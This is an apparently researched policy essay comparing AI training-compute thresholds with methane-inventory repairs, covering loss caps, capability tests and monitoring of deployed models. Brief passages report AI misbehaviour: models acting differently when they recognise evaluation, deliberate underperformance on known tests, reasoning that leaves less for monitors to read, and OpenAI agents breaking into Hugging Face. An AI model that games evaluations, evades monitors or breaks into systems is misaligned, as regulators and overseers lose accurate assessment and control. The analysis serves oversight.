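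Anthropic's disclosure provides a little evidence against bunching. A company aiming to stay just under 10^26 would use nearly that much compute, but according to 机器之心, McCandlish wrote that many of the Claude models took far less. It would also be odd for such a company to call for a lower threshold, as Anthropic did.

The evidence so far suggests that developers adopted reasoning models because they worked, and that thresholds had little influence on that choice. A few companies close to a threshold may still have made their training runs smaller to stay under it, and nobody outside those companies has the data to rule that out.

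### The proposal to limit pretraining loss

The current thresholds mostly impose duties such as testing and reporting, so a company may find it easier to comply than to redesign its training. A limit that developers promised not to cross would give them a much stronger reason to move work elsewhere.

On 22 November 2026 Pachocki proposed limits of that kind, with perplexity as the main measure. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the central passage. Developers would agree on a first limit, "based on perplexity and other measurements", and commit not to cross it until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. They would then set further limits in the same way. One possible milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, which checks the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

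Pachocki expects new transformative capabilities once loss (log-perplexity) on OpenAI's test data reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be. 机器之心 puts the loss of an unreleased OpenAI model from November at 0.732. If loss keeps falling at 0.156 a year, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months and 0.68 in about four, so a limit above that range would have to come very soon.

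Loss has an advantage over FLOP as a basis for a limit because it falls when developers learn to use compute more efficiently. A METR employee quoted by Don't Worry About the Vase thinks loss is much better than compute alone for this reason. Loss also saturates more slowly than benchmarks, and developers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins.

KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) lists four weaknesses that Pachocki acknowledges. Each lab measures loss on its own data, a loss figure doesn't measure what a model can do, reasoning training adds capability without lowering loss, and nobody knows how low loss can go.

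A shared test text would solve only part of the comparison problem. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic splits words into more tokens than OpenAI does. If two models predict a word equally well, with a total loss of 1.2, the one that splits it into two tokens has a loss of 0.6 per token and the one that splits it into three has 0.4. The second would look much closer to the limit. Measuring loss per character would remove this difference.

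Kaplan replied on 4 December that loss is an excellent research tool but has serious drawbacks as a limit. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports his view that loss usually indicates the least a finished model can do, but not the most. A cap between the losses of o3 and GPT-4.5 would have allowed o3 and stopped GPT-4.5, the weaker of the two finished models.

Kaplan also warns about displacement. According to 机器之心, he expects labs under a pretraining cap to apply much heavier reinforcement learning to smaller, cheaper base models. They might even move ordinary next-token prediction into the reinforcement learning stage, rather like moving gas from an open flare to an enclosed burner.

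Labs could also easily make their loss look worse, for example by changing how they lower the learning rate near the end of pretraining. The finished model might be just as good after reinforcement learning. Customers don't pay for low loss, so nothing would discourage this, whereas a lab that made its finished model worse would lose business.

Kaplan also thinks that the displaced work could be more dangerous. Anthropic trains models in thousands of reinforcement learning environments, each with its own tasks and scoring. If one of them accidentally rewards bad behaviour, heavier training reinforces it. In an automated audit of four Claude models that went through the same post-training process, the models with stronger pretraining misbehaved less:

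| Model | Misaligned behaviour score (lower is better) |
| --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

This only weakly supports the warning. All four models had similar post-training, so the audit didn't test what happens when a developer gives a small model much more reinforcement learning to make up for weaker pretraining. Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary and notes that Fable 5.2 was the most aware of being evaluated, so it may have behaved better because it recognised the test.

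Stronger pretraining carries a different risk. OpenAI found that models with lower loss can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor to read. Kaplan accepts this but expects the monitoring models to improve too. Neither company has shown which risk is larger.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had answered part of Kaplan's objection two days earlier. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) considered a simple version in which labs stop training models with lower perplexity for at least a few months. They think it would help, though less than other ways of slowing AI down. They argue that leaving out post-training makes the limit incomplete, but wouldn't make it harmful unless the limit crowded out better measures. They think a first real standard would more likely make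 limits on post-training easier to add later.

They do worry about companies gaming perplexity. A model that gave zero probability to the letter Z would have infinite perplexity on any text containing one, but could still be extremely capable. Auditors would catch that trick, but they might struggle to decide whether a company that stopped training on next-token prediction was cheating or had found a better method.

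Their other main concern is overhang, a stock of better training methods that labs discover during the pause but don't yet use. If the limit ended or a company broke it, progress could jump. Lorica notes that Anthropic raised this problem too. Larsen and colleagues answer that the pause is harmful only if a later jump does more harm than the extra time did good, and they would prefer to limit research on pretraining methods as well.

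Whether an incomplete limit helps depends on how much work moves and how dangerous that work is. Suppose capability rises by 15 points a year, ten from pretraining and five from post-training. If a cap stops the pretraining gain and labs shift enough effort to raise the post-training gain to eight points, progress still slows by almost half, which supports the AI Futures Project's position.

Suppose each point from post-training carries r times as much risk as a point from pretraining. The cap then changes the yearly increase in risk from 10 + 5r to 8r, which is a reduction as long as r is below about 3.3. If labs could replace all the lost progress, post-training would contribute 15 points, and the cap would increase risk whenever r was above 1.

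Larsen and colleagues think post-training alone could plausibly turn today's pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher, which could probably build smarter systems despite the cap. In that case, much more than three points' worth of progress might move, and Kaplan's warning would matter more. OpenAI made large gains from 2023 to 2025 while pretraining loss stayed almost flat, which makes that possibility hard to dismiss.

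On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks and focus on alignment research and protecting model weights from theft. If Anthropic published how much compute it used for reinforcement learning before and during the delay, outsiders could check whether training work had moved there from pretraining.

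## How methane inventories have been repaired

A government can correct its methane inventory without reducing emissions. If it raises the emission factor for a wellhead from 0.7 to 3.4 kg a day, the official total rises but the wells leak as much as before. If a company then repairs its wellheads, the inventory doesn't record the reduction, because each well still counts as 3.4 kg a day. More ambitious corrections have companies measure emissions at their own sites, or send someone to look when a satellite detects a plume. These cost more, and most work only if an operator chooses to act.

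### Better factors and a longer list

Adopting new factors takes little work once researchers have done the field measurements. The harder problem is that the new factors make companies look worse. Besides compiling the national inventory, the EPA runs the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program, under which large emitters report their own emissions each year. The Biden administration revised the programme's oil and gas rules, called Subpart W, to update the factors and add sources such as large accidental releases. Santarsiero (2026), in *Inside the Struggle to Dismantle America’s Greenhouse Gas Data*, quotes an analyst who warned a trade group in 2023 that the revision would be a "major PR headache".

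One consultant predicted in 2025 that some companies' reported emissions would rise four- to tenfold. Another said in spring 2026 that reported methane would rise by roughly 16%. Both could be right if most companies' figures barely change. EQT, a large gas producer, cited the new rule as one reason its reported emissions rose in 2025. But a 16% rise would close little of the gap in the Permian, where MethaneSAT's estimate was about four times the EPA's.

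In 2025 the Trump administration announced plans to repeal the whole reporting programme. Many oil and gas companies publicly asked the EPA to keep it, but documents Santarsiero describes show that the industry also pressed the agency to loosen Subpart W. The EPA's overhaul was still pending in August 2026.

### Company reports checked against whole sites

The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) runs the Oil and Gas Methane Partnership 2.0 (OGMP 2.0), a voluntary scheme that grades companies on how they arrive at their figures, not on how much they emit. It has five reporting levels:

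| Level | What the company reports |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | One total for a whole operation or country |
| 2 | Totals for a few broad categories, such as venting and flaring |
| 3 | A figure for each type of source, using generic emission factors |
| 4 | A figure for each type of source, using the company's own measurements or engineering calculations |
| 5 | Level 4, reconciled with separate measurements of whole sites |

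The scheme's Gold Standard requires levels 4 and 5. New members have three years to meet this standard at sites they operate and five at sites where they are only a partner. Level 4 is weaker than it sounds, because it allows the kind of simulation that misled the EPA about storage tanks.

At Level 5, a company reconciles its bottom-up and top-down estimates. Suppose it adds up the sources at a gas plant and gets 40 kg of methane an hour, but a drone survey of the whole plant gives 100. The company has to look for the other 60. If a flare has gone out, somebody can relight it. If a compressor was starting up during the flight, the emissions are real but brief, and the annual figure should include them only for the hours that compressors spend starting up. Replacing 40 with 100 without looking for the cause would leave the flare unlit in the first case and overstate annual emissions in the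 second.

Measurements can also show a company which fix is worth making. Woodside, an Australian gas producer, found that three turbines emitted 70% of the methane at one of its facilities, according to The Queenslander. Changing the guidance on the turbines' minimum load could save 700 tonnes a year.

Members pay for their own surveys, and the scheme's growth has slowed. In October 2025 it had 153 member companies, which accounted for 42% of world production, according to Down To Earth's *Plug the leaks* (2025). By November 2026 it had 164, which accounted for 43%, according to EcoPortal's *El PNUMA anuncia en la COP31 el bloqueo de 46 grandes fuentes* (2026), so the newcomers are probably small. Coverage varies a lot by country. Members produce 90% of Australia's oil and gas but only 16% of Canada's. Even in Australia, only 21% of the industry meets the highest standard.

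Down To Earth also reports that companies now track a third of oil and gas methane with real measurements. I think this overstates the progress. GreentechLead's *10 Facts from UNEP's Methane Report* breaks the third down into 65 companies that had reached the Gold Standard, with 17% of the world's oil and gas output, and 50 more that were working towards it, with 15%. So about half of the third came from companies that had not yet reached the standard. The third is also a share of output, not methane. Companies that measure carefully may well emit less per barrel than the rest, which would make their share of methane smaller.

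### Alerts to operators

UNEP's Methane Alert and Response System (MARS), launched in 2023, looks for large methane plumes without relying on companies to volunteer. Analysts search data from 35 satellite instruments, work out which site each plume came from and notify the government or the operator. They then monitor the site to see whether the emissions stop. The alerts are free, so a country needs only people to receive them and send out a crew.

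Energi Media's *Fossils’ response to methane leaks improves too slowly* reports that the response rate rose from 1% to 12% in the year to October 2025. The rate has hardly changed since, and Global Issues' *Satellites can now spot methane leaks in real time* (2026) put it at 13% in July. Pollution Online's *UNEP, Partners Ramp Up Efforts To Address Major Methane Leaks* (2026) gives the number of alerts in June. The last two counts of stopped sources come from Baker's *UN satellite programme curbs more than 40 methane ‘super-emitters’ since 2023* (2026) and Sustainability Online's *Action to address methane emissions continues to accelerate* (2026).

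| Date | Alerts sent so far | Response rate | Sources confirmed stopped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| November 2024 | – | 1% | 6 |
| October 2025 | More than 3,500 | 12% | 25 |
| Mid-2026 | More than 5,000 | 13% | 41 |
| November 2026 | – | – | 46, in 13 countries |

An operator can respond by explaining what it found, without repairing the leak. Dividing 46 by 5,000 doesn't give a success rate, because one persistent leak can set off dozens of alerts.

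Some countries do far better than the low average. Yemen, Argentina and Oman respond to all or nearly all of their alerts, and ten countries have reached a response rate of 80%. UNEP wants to make that the worldwide rate by 2030, with money from Bloomberg Philanthropies. If the world as a whole responds to 13%, those ten countries can have received at most about 16% of the alerts, and the rest went to countries that mostly don't respond. New Energy World (2026) cites UNEP's view that some of those countries face technical barriers and others need to give methane more priority.

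Turkmenistan received 192 alerts in a year, according to The Times of Central Asia's *Turkmenistan Methane Emissions Under Scrutiny After 192 UN Alerts* (2026). UNEP has confirmed that operators there stopped eight major leaks. The first two cases date from November 2024. Two more followed in February 2026 at Dauletabad, one of the country's largest gas fields, and the latest in March in Lebap Province. Kazakhstan also has eight confirmed cases. The IEA estimates that Turkmenistan's emissions from super-emitter events grew by more than 15% a year between 2020 and 2023. Eight repairs are few against such growth, though the growth came before the repairs and so doesn't show that they failed.

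The amount of methane the alerts have saved is hard to estimate because it depends on how much longer the sources would have leaked, which nobody can observe. UNEP compares the effect to taking 26 million cars off the road for a year, but that figure seems to describe what the sources emitted before they stopped. UNEP also equates the latest five sources, at 125,000 tonnes of methane, with nearly 2.5 million cars. At that rate, 26 million cars correspond to about 1.3 million tonnes. Baker reports that the first 41 sources had released about 1.2 million tonnes since early 2023, and adding the latest five also gives about 1.3 million.

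The United States gave its alerts legal force. Under the Super Emitter Program, part of a 2024 regulation, the EPA certifies outside groups to report releases of at least 100 kg an hour. An operator who receives a notice has five days to start investigating and 15 to report back. On 27 October 2026 the EPA proposed to abolish the programme. In its *Fact Sheet* (2026), the EPA cites legal concerns, questions whether the programme is necessary and argues that operators already get timely information from other sources. It doesn't report how many leaks operators found or fixed after a notice, which would be the obvious test of that argument. The $45 billion in savings it claims is for a package of changes to the oil and gas rules that includes this one.

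The proposal isn't final. The comment period lasts at least 48 days after official publication, so the programme should remain in law until at least mid-December. Spark Climate Solutions' *Methane Action Needs Coordination Now More Than Ever* (2026) points out that if the programme ends, satellites and aircraft will still detect the leaks, but the federal government won't act on the data.

### Import rules

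The EU imports most of its oil and gas, so measuring only European wells would miss most of the methane emitted in producing the fuel it burns. Its Methane Regulation, adopted in 2024, extends to foreign producers through the companies that buy from them. For contracts signed or renewed after 4 August 2024, importers must show that the producer monitors methane under rules equivalent to the EU's or meets an accepted company standard. Later they must report the fuel's methane intensity (the methane emitted per unit of energy), and eventually that intensity must stay below a maximum set by the European Commission.

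Monitoring has to come first because a limit on methane intensity depends on accurate measurements. Inside Climate News' *Senator Launches Investigation Into Methane Pollution in the Permian Basin* gives MethaneSAT's early figure for the Permian, 2.4% of the gas sold. At that rate, a producer whose emission factors understated its methane by a factor of four would report 0.6% and have a price advantage over a competitor that measured honestly.

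The regulation was due to apply to importers from 1 January 2027. In October 2026 the Commission proposed a one-year delay, citing high energy prices. Governments backed that proposal on 6 November, according to the Council of the EU's *Methane regulation* (2026), but on 19 November negotiators for the Council and Parliament agreed on a two-year delay. The new dates are 1 January 2029 for monitoring and 5 August 2030 for reporting intensity, according to The Brussels Times' *EU delays methane rules for fossil fuel imports, citing energy-market pressures* (2026). Parliament approved the deal on 26 November by 341 votes to 224, though it still needed formal endorsement, The Brussels Times' *MEPs back 2-year delay of methane monitoring for EU's energy importers* (2026) reports.

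The original timetable also has the maximum intensity taking effect on 5 August 2030. If that date stands, importers will start reporting intensity on the day the limit takes effect, without the two years of data they would otherwise have had.

Importers had warned that they might not find enough compliant fuel during a supply crisis linked to war in the Middle East. The risk of a shortage is the main drawback of this kind of repair, and it is greatest when energy is scarce. The benefit so far is mostly interest from exporters. Turkmen officials have discussed methane regulation with the Clean Air Task Force, an advocacy group, which says the government wants to understand the EU's standards. But Turkmenistan has no large pipeline to Europe, so it has little to lose for now.

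### Why better detection did not cut emissions by itself

Monitoring expanded greatly, yet methane emissions from the energy sector showed no sign of falling in 2025, according to TradeArabia's *Surveillance expansion exposes fossil fuel methane mitigation failures* (2026). Satellites also detect only part of the world's methane emissions. UNEP scientist Stefan Schwietzke told the magazine Eos that super-emitters account for a minority of the total, so stopping them all would still leave most emissions in place.

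High costs don't fully explain why methane leaks go unrepaired. Xinhua's *COP31 summit mobilizes over 480 mln USD to curb methane, super pollutants* (2026) quotes the UN's climate chief, Simon Stiell, as saying that existing technology could eliminate 70% of oil and gas methane at low or no net cost. But a repair that pays for itself may still earn too little to interest an operator. At an illustrative price of $3 per million British thermal units, the 700 tonnes that Woodside could save would sell for about $110,000 a year. An operator with no pipeline can't sell the gas.

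Other repairs cost money. Health Policy Watch's *world falls far short of methane cut targets halfway to 2030 deadline* reports that more than 80% of the possible cuts across all sectors cost less than $36 per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent. If a tonne of methane counts as 28 tonnes of carbon dioxide, that is up to about $1,000 per tonne of methane. Few companies would pay that much unless a law, a fee or a customer made them.

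Measurements from the Delaware Basin, part of the Permian, provide some evidence that laws reduce methane losses. In 2021 New Mexico required operators to look for leaks regularly, limit venting and flaring, and capture 98% of their gas by the end of 2026. Texas, which shares the basin, has no such rules. Inside Climate News reports that MethaneSAT measured losses of about 1.2% of marketed gas on the New Mexico side and 3.1% on the Texas side.

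A capture rule can lower that percentage without stopping a leak, because operators sell gas they would have flared. This can't explain much of the gap here, since New Mexico's operators would have to sell about 2.6 times as much gas while leaking the same amount. A bigger weakness is that MethaneSAT has no measurements from before 2021. Sherwin and colleagues had earlier used aircraft data to estimate a rate of 9.6% for the New Mexico Permian. The difference between the two estimates probably reflects both a fall in emissions and a disagreement between the methods. Charlie Barrett, who films leaks for the nonprofit Oilfield Witness, has seen no progress in the state.

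Publishing the Permian discrepancy led to an inquiry but, so far, no known change. In March 2026 Sheldon Whitehouse, the senior Democrat on the Senate's environment committee, wrote to the basin's eight largest producers, including ExxonMobil and Chevron. He asked how they measure methane and what they are doing about it, and requested answers by 1 April. No findings appear to have followed, and a senator in the minority can't compel companies to answer.

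The inquiry may also have been slightly misdirected. The Senate Environment and Public Works Committee's *Recent satellite data show methane emissions four times higher than industry reports* treats the EPA's inventory as what companies report, but the EPA calculates it, largely from emission factors. A company could therefore have followed every reporting rule and still contributed to the gap.

### After MethaneSAT failed

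Alerts to operators continued after MethaneSAT lost power in June 2025 because MARS draws on many other instruments. GHGSat has 14 satellites, and Tanager-1 has identified around 200 highly persistent oil and gas sources in 18 countries, according to the IEA. Pipeline leaks account for almost 40% of the emissions from those sources.

None of these fully replaces the lost MethaneSAT, and having several satellites protects a measurement only if at least two of them can make it. GHGSat and Tanager-1 measure individual plumes, not regional totals. TROPOMI can be used to estimate totals, but typically in squares 25 km across, compared with 4 km for MethaneSAT.

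MethaneSAT cost $88 million and returned about 13 months of data. That is enough to compare regions but not to follow one over time, as Rob Jackson told Inside Climate News. The Environmental Defense Fund hasn't decided whether to launch another. Donors at the UN climate summit in November 2026 pledged more than $480 million for methane and similar pollutants, but that has to cover farming, waste, cooking and cooling as well as energy. A grant to launch a satellite also doesn't necessarily cover its replacement.

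Space agencies in Europe and Japan are adding their own methane satellites. Public funding for satellites may be steadier than charitable funding, but public funding can end too, as the EPA's unpublished inventory shows. New Mexico must capture 98% of its gas by the end of December 2026, and the satellite that compared the state with Texas can't repeat the comparison.

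## Choosing a repair for training-compute thresholds

Some repairs for methane inventories have close equivalents for compute thresholds, but others don't, because nobody can measure AI capability the way satellites measure methane.

### Which methane repairs carry over

Methane is a single substance, so emissions from different sources can be added together. Ten leaks of 5 kg an hour put 50 kg an hour into the air, and a regional measurement includes all of it, even if some of the wells aren't on any list. AI capability has no agreed unit, and two models that each score 130 on Epoch AI's index don't add up to one that scores 260. Capability also doesn't accumulate anywhere that a regulator could measure the total. A regulator therefore has to check models one at a time, and can't detect an unreported model by comparing reports with a measured total.

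A survey crew can also measure a plume without the operator's consent. Testers can buy access to a model once it is on sale, but they need the developer's help to test an unreleased model, or a released one without its safeguards. Even a developer that gives access may limit what testers publish. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR a high level of access to judge how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the details could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, but outsiders can't recalculate them the way Rutherford and colleagues could recalculate the EPA's leak factors.

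Methane also does damage whether or not anybody counts it, so every missing tonne matters. Training compute harms nobody by itself. Officials use it only to decide which models to examine, so the count can be much cruder than a methane inventory. An inventory that is 40% too low is badly wrong, but if the EU's compute count were 40% too low, the EU would miss only models whose true total is between 10^25 and about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP.

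Lowering a threshold is much like updating an old emission factor, and counting another stage of training is much like adding a source to the inventory. Satellite alerts are hard to adapt to AI training because they depend on detecting a source without the operator's cooperation. The comparison of bottom-up and top-down figures can be partly adapted. A regulator can test a finished model and ask why it is stronger than its training compute would suggest, but can't do the same for all of a country's models at once.

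### Keeping the threshold as a first filter

Heim and Koessler say a first filter should help regulators anticipate risky models and make companies put enough resources into understanding them. They would also allow precautions above the threshold, as long as regulators can remove any that prove unnecessary. They think most requirements in AI law shouldn't depend on compute.

They accept that there are better guides to risk, including capability tests and effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better methods. But those are harder to measure.

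Suppose developers train 100 large models in a year and ten are dangerous. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP flags 20 models, including six of the dangerous ones, while a threshold of 10^25 flags 50, including nine. Moving to the lower threshold means testing 30 more models to find three more dangerous ones. At $2 million a test, each additional dangerous model found costs $20 million, which is cheap if a missed model could do billions of dollars of damage.

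Sara Hooker, who led the research arm of the AI company Cohere, argued in 2024 that compute thresholds were a poor way to govern AI. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) sets out the argument for policymakers. Regulators who use a threshold assume that compute indicates capability and that capability indicates risk, and Hooker doubts both. Better data, fine-tuning, tools and new designs can make a model more capable with little extra compute. A model's risk also depends on its training data, where people use it and how much safety work went into it. Developers might game the threshold, and regulators might neglect harms that smaller models already cause.

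One of Cohere's examples is Falcon 180B, a model with 180 billion parameters that performs worse than Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion. Falcon is about 22 times larger, but by the usual formula it took only about five times as much compute, because it was trained on about 3.5 trillion tokens and Llama on about 15 trillion. Both models used well below 10^25 FLOP, so no threshold would have treated them differently. The example shows that compute is a rough guide to performance, but it is weaker evidence about models near the legal thresholds.

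Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker raises some relevant problems but misses what thresholds are for and describes the existing laws inaccurately. Hooker's objections would be very strong against a law that set safety measures by compute alone, but the EU AI Act uses compute mainly to decide which developers must evaluate their models.

Cohere contrasts compute with measures such as low birth weight, whose link to harm is well established. But the comparison arguably supports the case for compute thresholds, because doctors use a birth weight below 2.5 kg to decide which babies to watch, even though it doesn't show that a baby is ill.

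Events since 2024 have favoured Hooker's view of the link between compute and capability. Heim and Koessler expected more efficient training to weaken that link gradually, leaving time to adjust the threshold. Two years later, Anthropic was releasing frontier models trained with less compute than California's threshold. That is a good reason to change the threshold but a weak one for removing it, because a regulator would then have to examine every model or rely on developers to volunteer. Cohere suggests thresholds that change over time, clearer rules for counting FLOP and other criteria alongside compute, rather than abolition.

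Hooker's doubt about the link between capability and risk is harder to answer, and it applies equally to most of the alternatives. Even a perfect capability test would not show who will use a model or for what.

### Counting more stages, or weighting them

Adding a missing stage makes the most sense where a lot of a model's compute or capability comes from work the law doesn't mention. Distillation is the clearest case. Epoch AI describes DistilBERT, an early distilled model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities and took about 3% as much compute to train. Including the teacher's training would multiply DistilBERT's total compute by about 34.

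That rule would also catch weak models. If a university distils a tiny model from a teacher trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, the tiny model's total would exceed the EU threshold, however little it can do. A legislature could exempt student models that are far less capable than their teachers, but officials would then have to test the student models, which counting compute was supposed to make unnecessary.

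Other additions would change the total less. Generating synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4 model took about a quarter as much compute as its pretraining budget, and Epoch AI calls that an extreme case. Adding 25% would push a model past a threshold of 10^25 FLOP only if its pretraining total was already above 8 × 10^24. Some valuable work uses hardly any compute. Kimi K2's developers, for example, used models to write training environments for the Chinese model, including the tasks and scoring guides. A FLOP total can include the operations this took, but it can't reflect how much the model learned from the environments.

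Heim and Koessler's argument that post-training is too small to count is weaker now than when they made it. Their point that companies repeatedly fine-tune the same model still has some force, though the EU's one-third rule exempts most companies that make small modifications.

Weighting the stages would go further by making a FLOP of reinforcement learning count for more than a FLOP of pretraining. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^24 FLOP for pretraining and 5 × 10^23 for reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning has a weight of 2, the total is 9 × 10^24, which is below the EU threshold, but a weight of 5 raises it to 1.05 × 10^25, which is above. Both weights are well within the range the evidence allows, so the official who chooses the weight would also be deciding whether to regulate the model.

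A wrong weight would also give developers a reason to move compute from one use to another. If the law multiplied reinforcement learning compute by five after its real advantage had disappeared, a developer could lower its official total by shifting compute back to pretraining. Epoch AI argues that researchers don't yet understand enough about how each use of compute contributes to capability, or how the uses interact, to build a reliable measure.

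### Lowering the number

Lowering the threshold directly corrects for the outdated conversion factor that Anthropic's disclosure revealed. It is also the simplest repair to write into law, since a legislature needs to change only one figure. Anthropic's proposed threshold of 10^25 for large developers would cover many of the models that California's law misses.

The repair is temporary, though. If the threefold efficiency gain that Nesov guesses for 2026 happened every year, a capability that took 10^26 FLOP at first would take about 3.3 × 10^25 after one year, 1.1 × 10^25 after two and 3.7 × 10^24 after three. A threshold of 10^25 would no longer cover it after a little over two years.

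Lawmakers might then want to set the threshold at 10^24 operations. At 40% utilisation, 1,000 H100 chips can perform that many in about a month. At an illustrative price of $2 per chip per hour, the run would cost about $1.4 million. A threshold that low would cover many small companies and some universities, which lawmakers had wanted to leave out.

backslashN draws a more worrying conclusion for international agreements that rely on watching large groups of chips. One proposal, called Plan A, would let developers publish better training methods safely because inspectors would monitor every cluster big enough to exploit them. If a frontier model needs less compute than the inspectors watch for, publishing the methods would spread the capability. backslashN hopes to have misread the implications, and Anthropic's strongest models may well have used more than 10^26 FLOP. But if efficiency keeps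 improving, the same problem would reach those models later.

There are also reasons to raise a threshold. Heim and Koessler note that experience may show that models of a certain size are fairly harmless, and that cheaper chips bring more small developers above any fixed threshold. Society may also get better at coping with misuse.

Defining the threshold relative to the largest recent training runs, for example as a tenth of the biggest, would avoid repeated votes and keep the number of covered models manageable. However, a model that could help someone attack a power grid in 2026 could still do so in 2029, when a relative threshold might have risen above the compute used to train it. A threshold that falls over time tracks the danger better, but it covers more and more developers.

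Epoch AI points out that regularly updating the threshold would be enough if only pretraining efficiency were changing. But an updated threshold would still treat two models with the same total training compute alike, even if one had gained much more from reinforcement learning.

### Triggering on tested capability

A capability trigger applies when a model can do something specified in the law, whether it gained that ability through pretraining, distillation or reinforcement learning. Some developers already use such triggers voluntarily. The Frontier Model Forum describes company frameworks that name capabilities that would be intolerable without safeguards, such as helping people with basic technical training make and deploy biological or chemical weapons. To test for this, evaluators can have novices simulate the main steps, some with the model and some without, and compare how often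 each group succeeds.

The result depends on the test conditions, so the law has to state them. Suppose it covers any model with a time horizon of at least eight hours on hacking tasks. In AISI's tests, frontier models had a horizon of about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. A developer testing such a model would therefore find it far below the eight-hour threshold with the smaller budget and far above it with the larger one. If the horizon grows at a steady proportional rate between those two budgets, the model reaches eight hours at about 21 million tokens.

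A capability trigger must therefore fix the test budget. Otherwise the developer can determine the result by choosing when to stop testing. The law also needs to state the tools and scaffolding, the number of attempts and the success rate, since a time horizon for 50% success is longer than one for 80%. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* gives a higher forecast for agents with better scaffolds, tools and prompts than for agents that nobody has optimised. Regulators should usually test under the better conditions, because a determined attacker would use them.

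Testing a model with a high token budget takes little compute compared with training it. Running AISI's 71 hacking challenges once, with a budget of 50 million tokens each, takes at most about 3.6 billion tokens. For a model with 100 billion active parameters, that is roughly 7 × 10^20 FLOP, less than 0.01% of a 10^25 FLOP training run. Skilled staff, secure access and delay are bigger burdens than compute.

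A set of tasks also stays useful for only a short time. Understanding AI traces this for MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 scored 86.4% by 2023 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much higher than 93%, and companies have stopped reporting MMLU scores.

A test that every strong model passes can still work as a trigger. Once a model passes eight hours, the law covers it, whether the true figure is 20 hours or 200. But companies also use tests to argue that a model's risk is below some upper bound, as *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* explains, and a test that every strong model passes can't support that argument. The essay suggests measuring models on unsolved problems. Their answers can't have leaked into the training data, but a model that fails at famous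 open problems may still be very good at breaking into computers.

A developer could also hide a model's capability by training it to do badly on a known set of tasks, or the model might recognise a test and behave differently. A gas leak doesn't change because someone is measuring it. Secret tasks and access to the model's internals would help, but both need the developer to cooperate.

The last difficulty is timing, since nobody can test a model before training it. Using a compute threshold as a first filter avoids this problem for large runs. Models below the threshold would still go untested unless the regulator also tested some of them, perhaps a random sample plus any that did surprisingly well on public benchmarks.

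### Monitoring how people run models

Adding all the compute used to run a model to its training total would mostly measure popularity.

Suppose a small model has 10 billion active parameters and took 10^24 FLOP to train. Each day it generates a billion answers of about 1,000 tokens, which takes 2 × 10^22 FLOP. If the compute used to run the model counted, it would pass the EU threshold after about 15 months without becoming more capable. Now suppose a criminal group uses a model with 100 billion active parameters to attack 50 companies, using 50 million tokens on each. The attacks would add only 5 × 10^20 FLOP to that model's total, about 0.005% of the EU threshold.

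Compute per task separates the two:

compute per task = 2 × active parameters × tokens used on the task, over all attempts

An ordinary answer from the small model takes 2 × 10^13 FLOP. Each attack takes 10^19, or 500,000 times as much. A popular chatbot would not trigger a rule based on very high compute for a single task, but the attacks could.

Measuring compute per task would flag plenty of innocent work too. An engineer who has an AI agent rewrite a large program may use as many tokens as a hacker, so the measure can only select cases for review. An attacker could split one job among many accounts to make it look like several small ones. To prevent that, a provider would have to link the accounts and probably read some of their requests.

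Ansari surveyed 20 ways to monitor running models, verify claims about them or enforce limits, and judged that 15 already have a technical basis in commercial products. These judgements cover whether the technology exists, not whether it would be good enough for law. A second rater checked seven of the 20 and agreed exactly on five. More seriously, the tools work only if the company running the model cooperates and the user isn't especially skilled. None was adequate against a well-resourced state running its own models.

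Cloud companies could do some of this work, because they know who rents their chips and could keep records of heavy use. But while a large training run involves one identifiable customer and a long booking, running a model produces a huge number of small requests, many sent by other software. Checking individual requests also intrudes on users' privacy far more than checking a training run does. Cloud monitoring would also miss anyone who downloads an open model and runs it on private hardware.

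A less intrusive law could make developers test each model at the highest compute per task that they let customers use, which wouldn't require reading anyone's requests. A company that limited its agents to 10 million tokens per task would test at 10 million, and would have to test again before raising the limit to 50 million. Open models have no such limit, so the regulator would have to choose the level for testing, perhaps based on how much compute a serious attacker could afford.

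### Regulating the company instead of the model

Epoch AI suggests that lawmakers could regulate whole organisations, which would avoid arguments about which compute belongs to which model. A developer could train 30 models with 3 × 10^25 FLOP each, using 9 × 10^26 FLOP in all, without any model crossing California's threshold. A rule based on the company's yearly research compute would count abandoned runs, teacher models and reinforcement learning, so moving work from one to another would not change the total.

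Duties on a company can also cover models it never releases and incidents whose cause isn't yet clear. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company-wide duty to report serious break-ins wouldn't have depended on how much compute was used to train the model.

A rule that applies to whole companies is imprecise, however. A revenue trigger would cover supermarkets that make a few small models and miss a well-funded start-up that sells nothing. A trigger based on research compute fits better, but it can still miss a small team that uses little compute to distil a strong model or improve an open one. Large companies could divide the work among subsidiaries and contractors, so the law would need to treat the whole group as one organisation. A company with one dangerous model and 20 harmless ones might have to do paperwork for all 21, unless the strictest duties still depended on tests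 of each model.

Epoch AI also suggests regulating particular applications where AI could do serious harm. This is the most direct answer to Hooker's point that risk depends on use, and it would also apply to small models. It would help less with general agents, because customers can use them for almost any task.

### Publishing how compute is allocated

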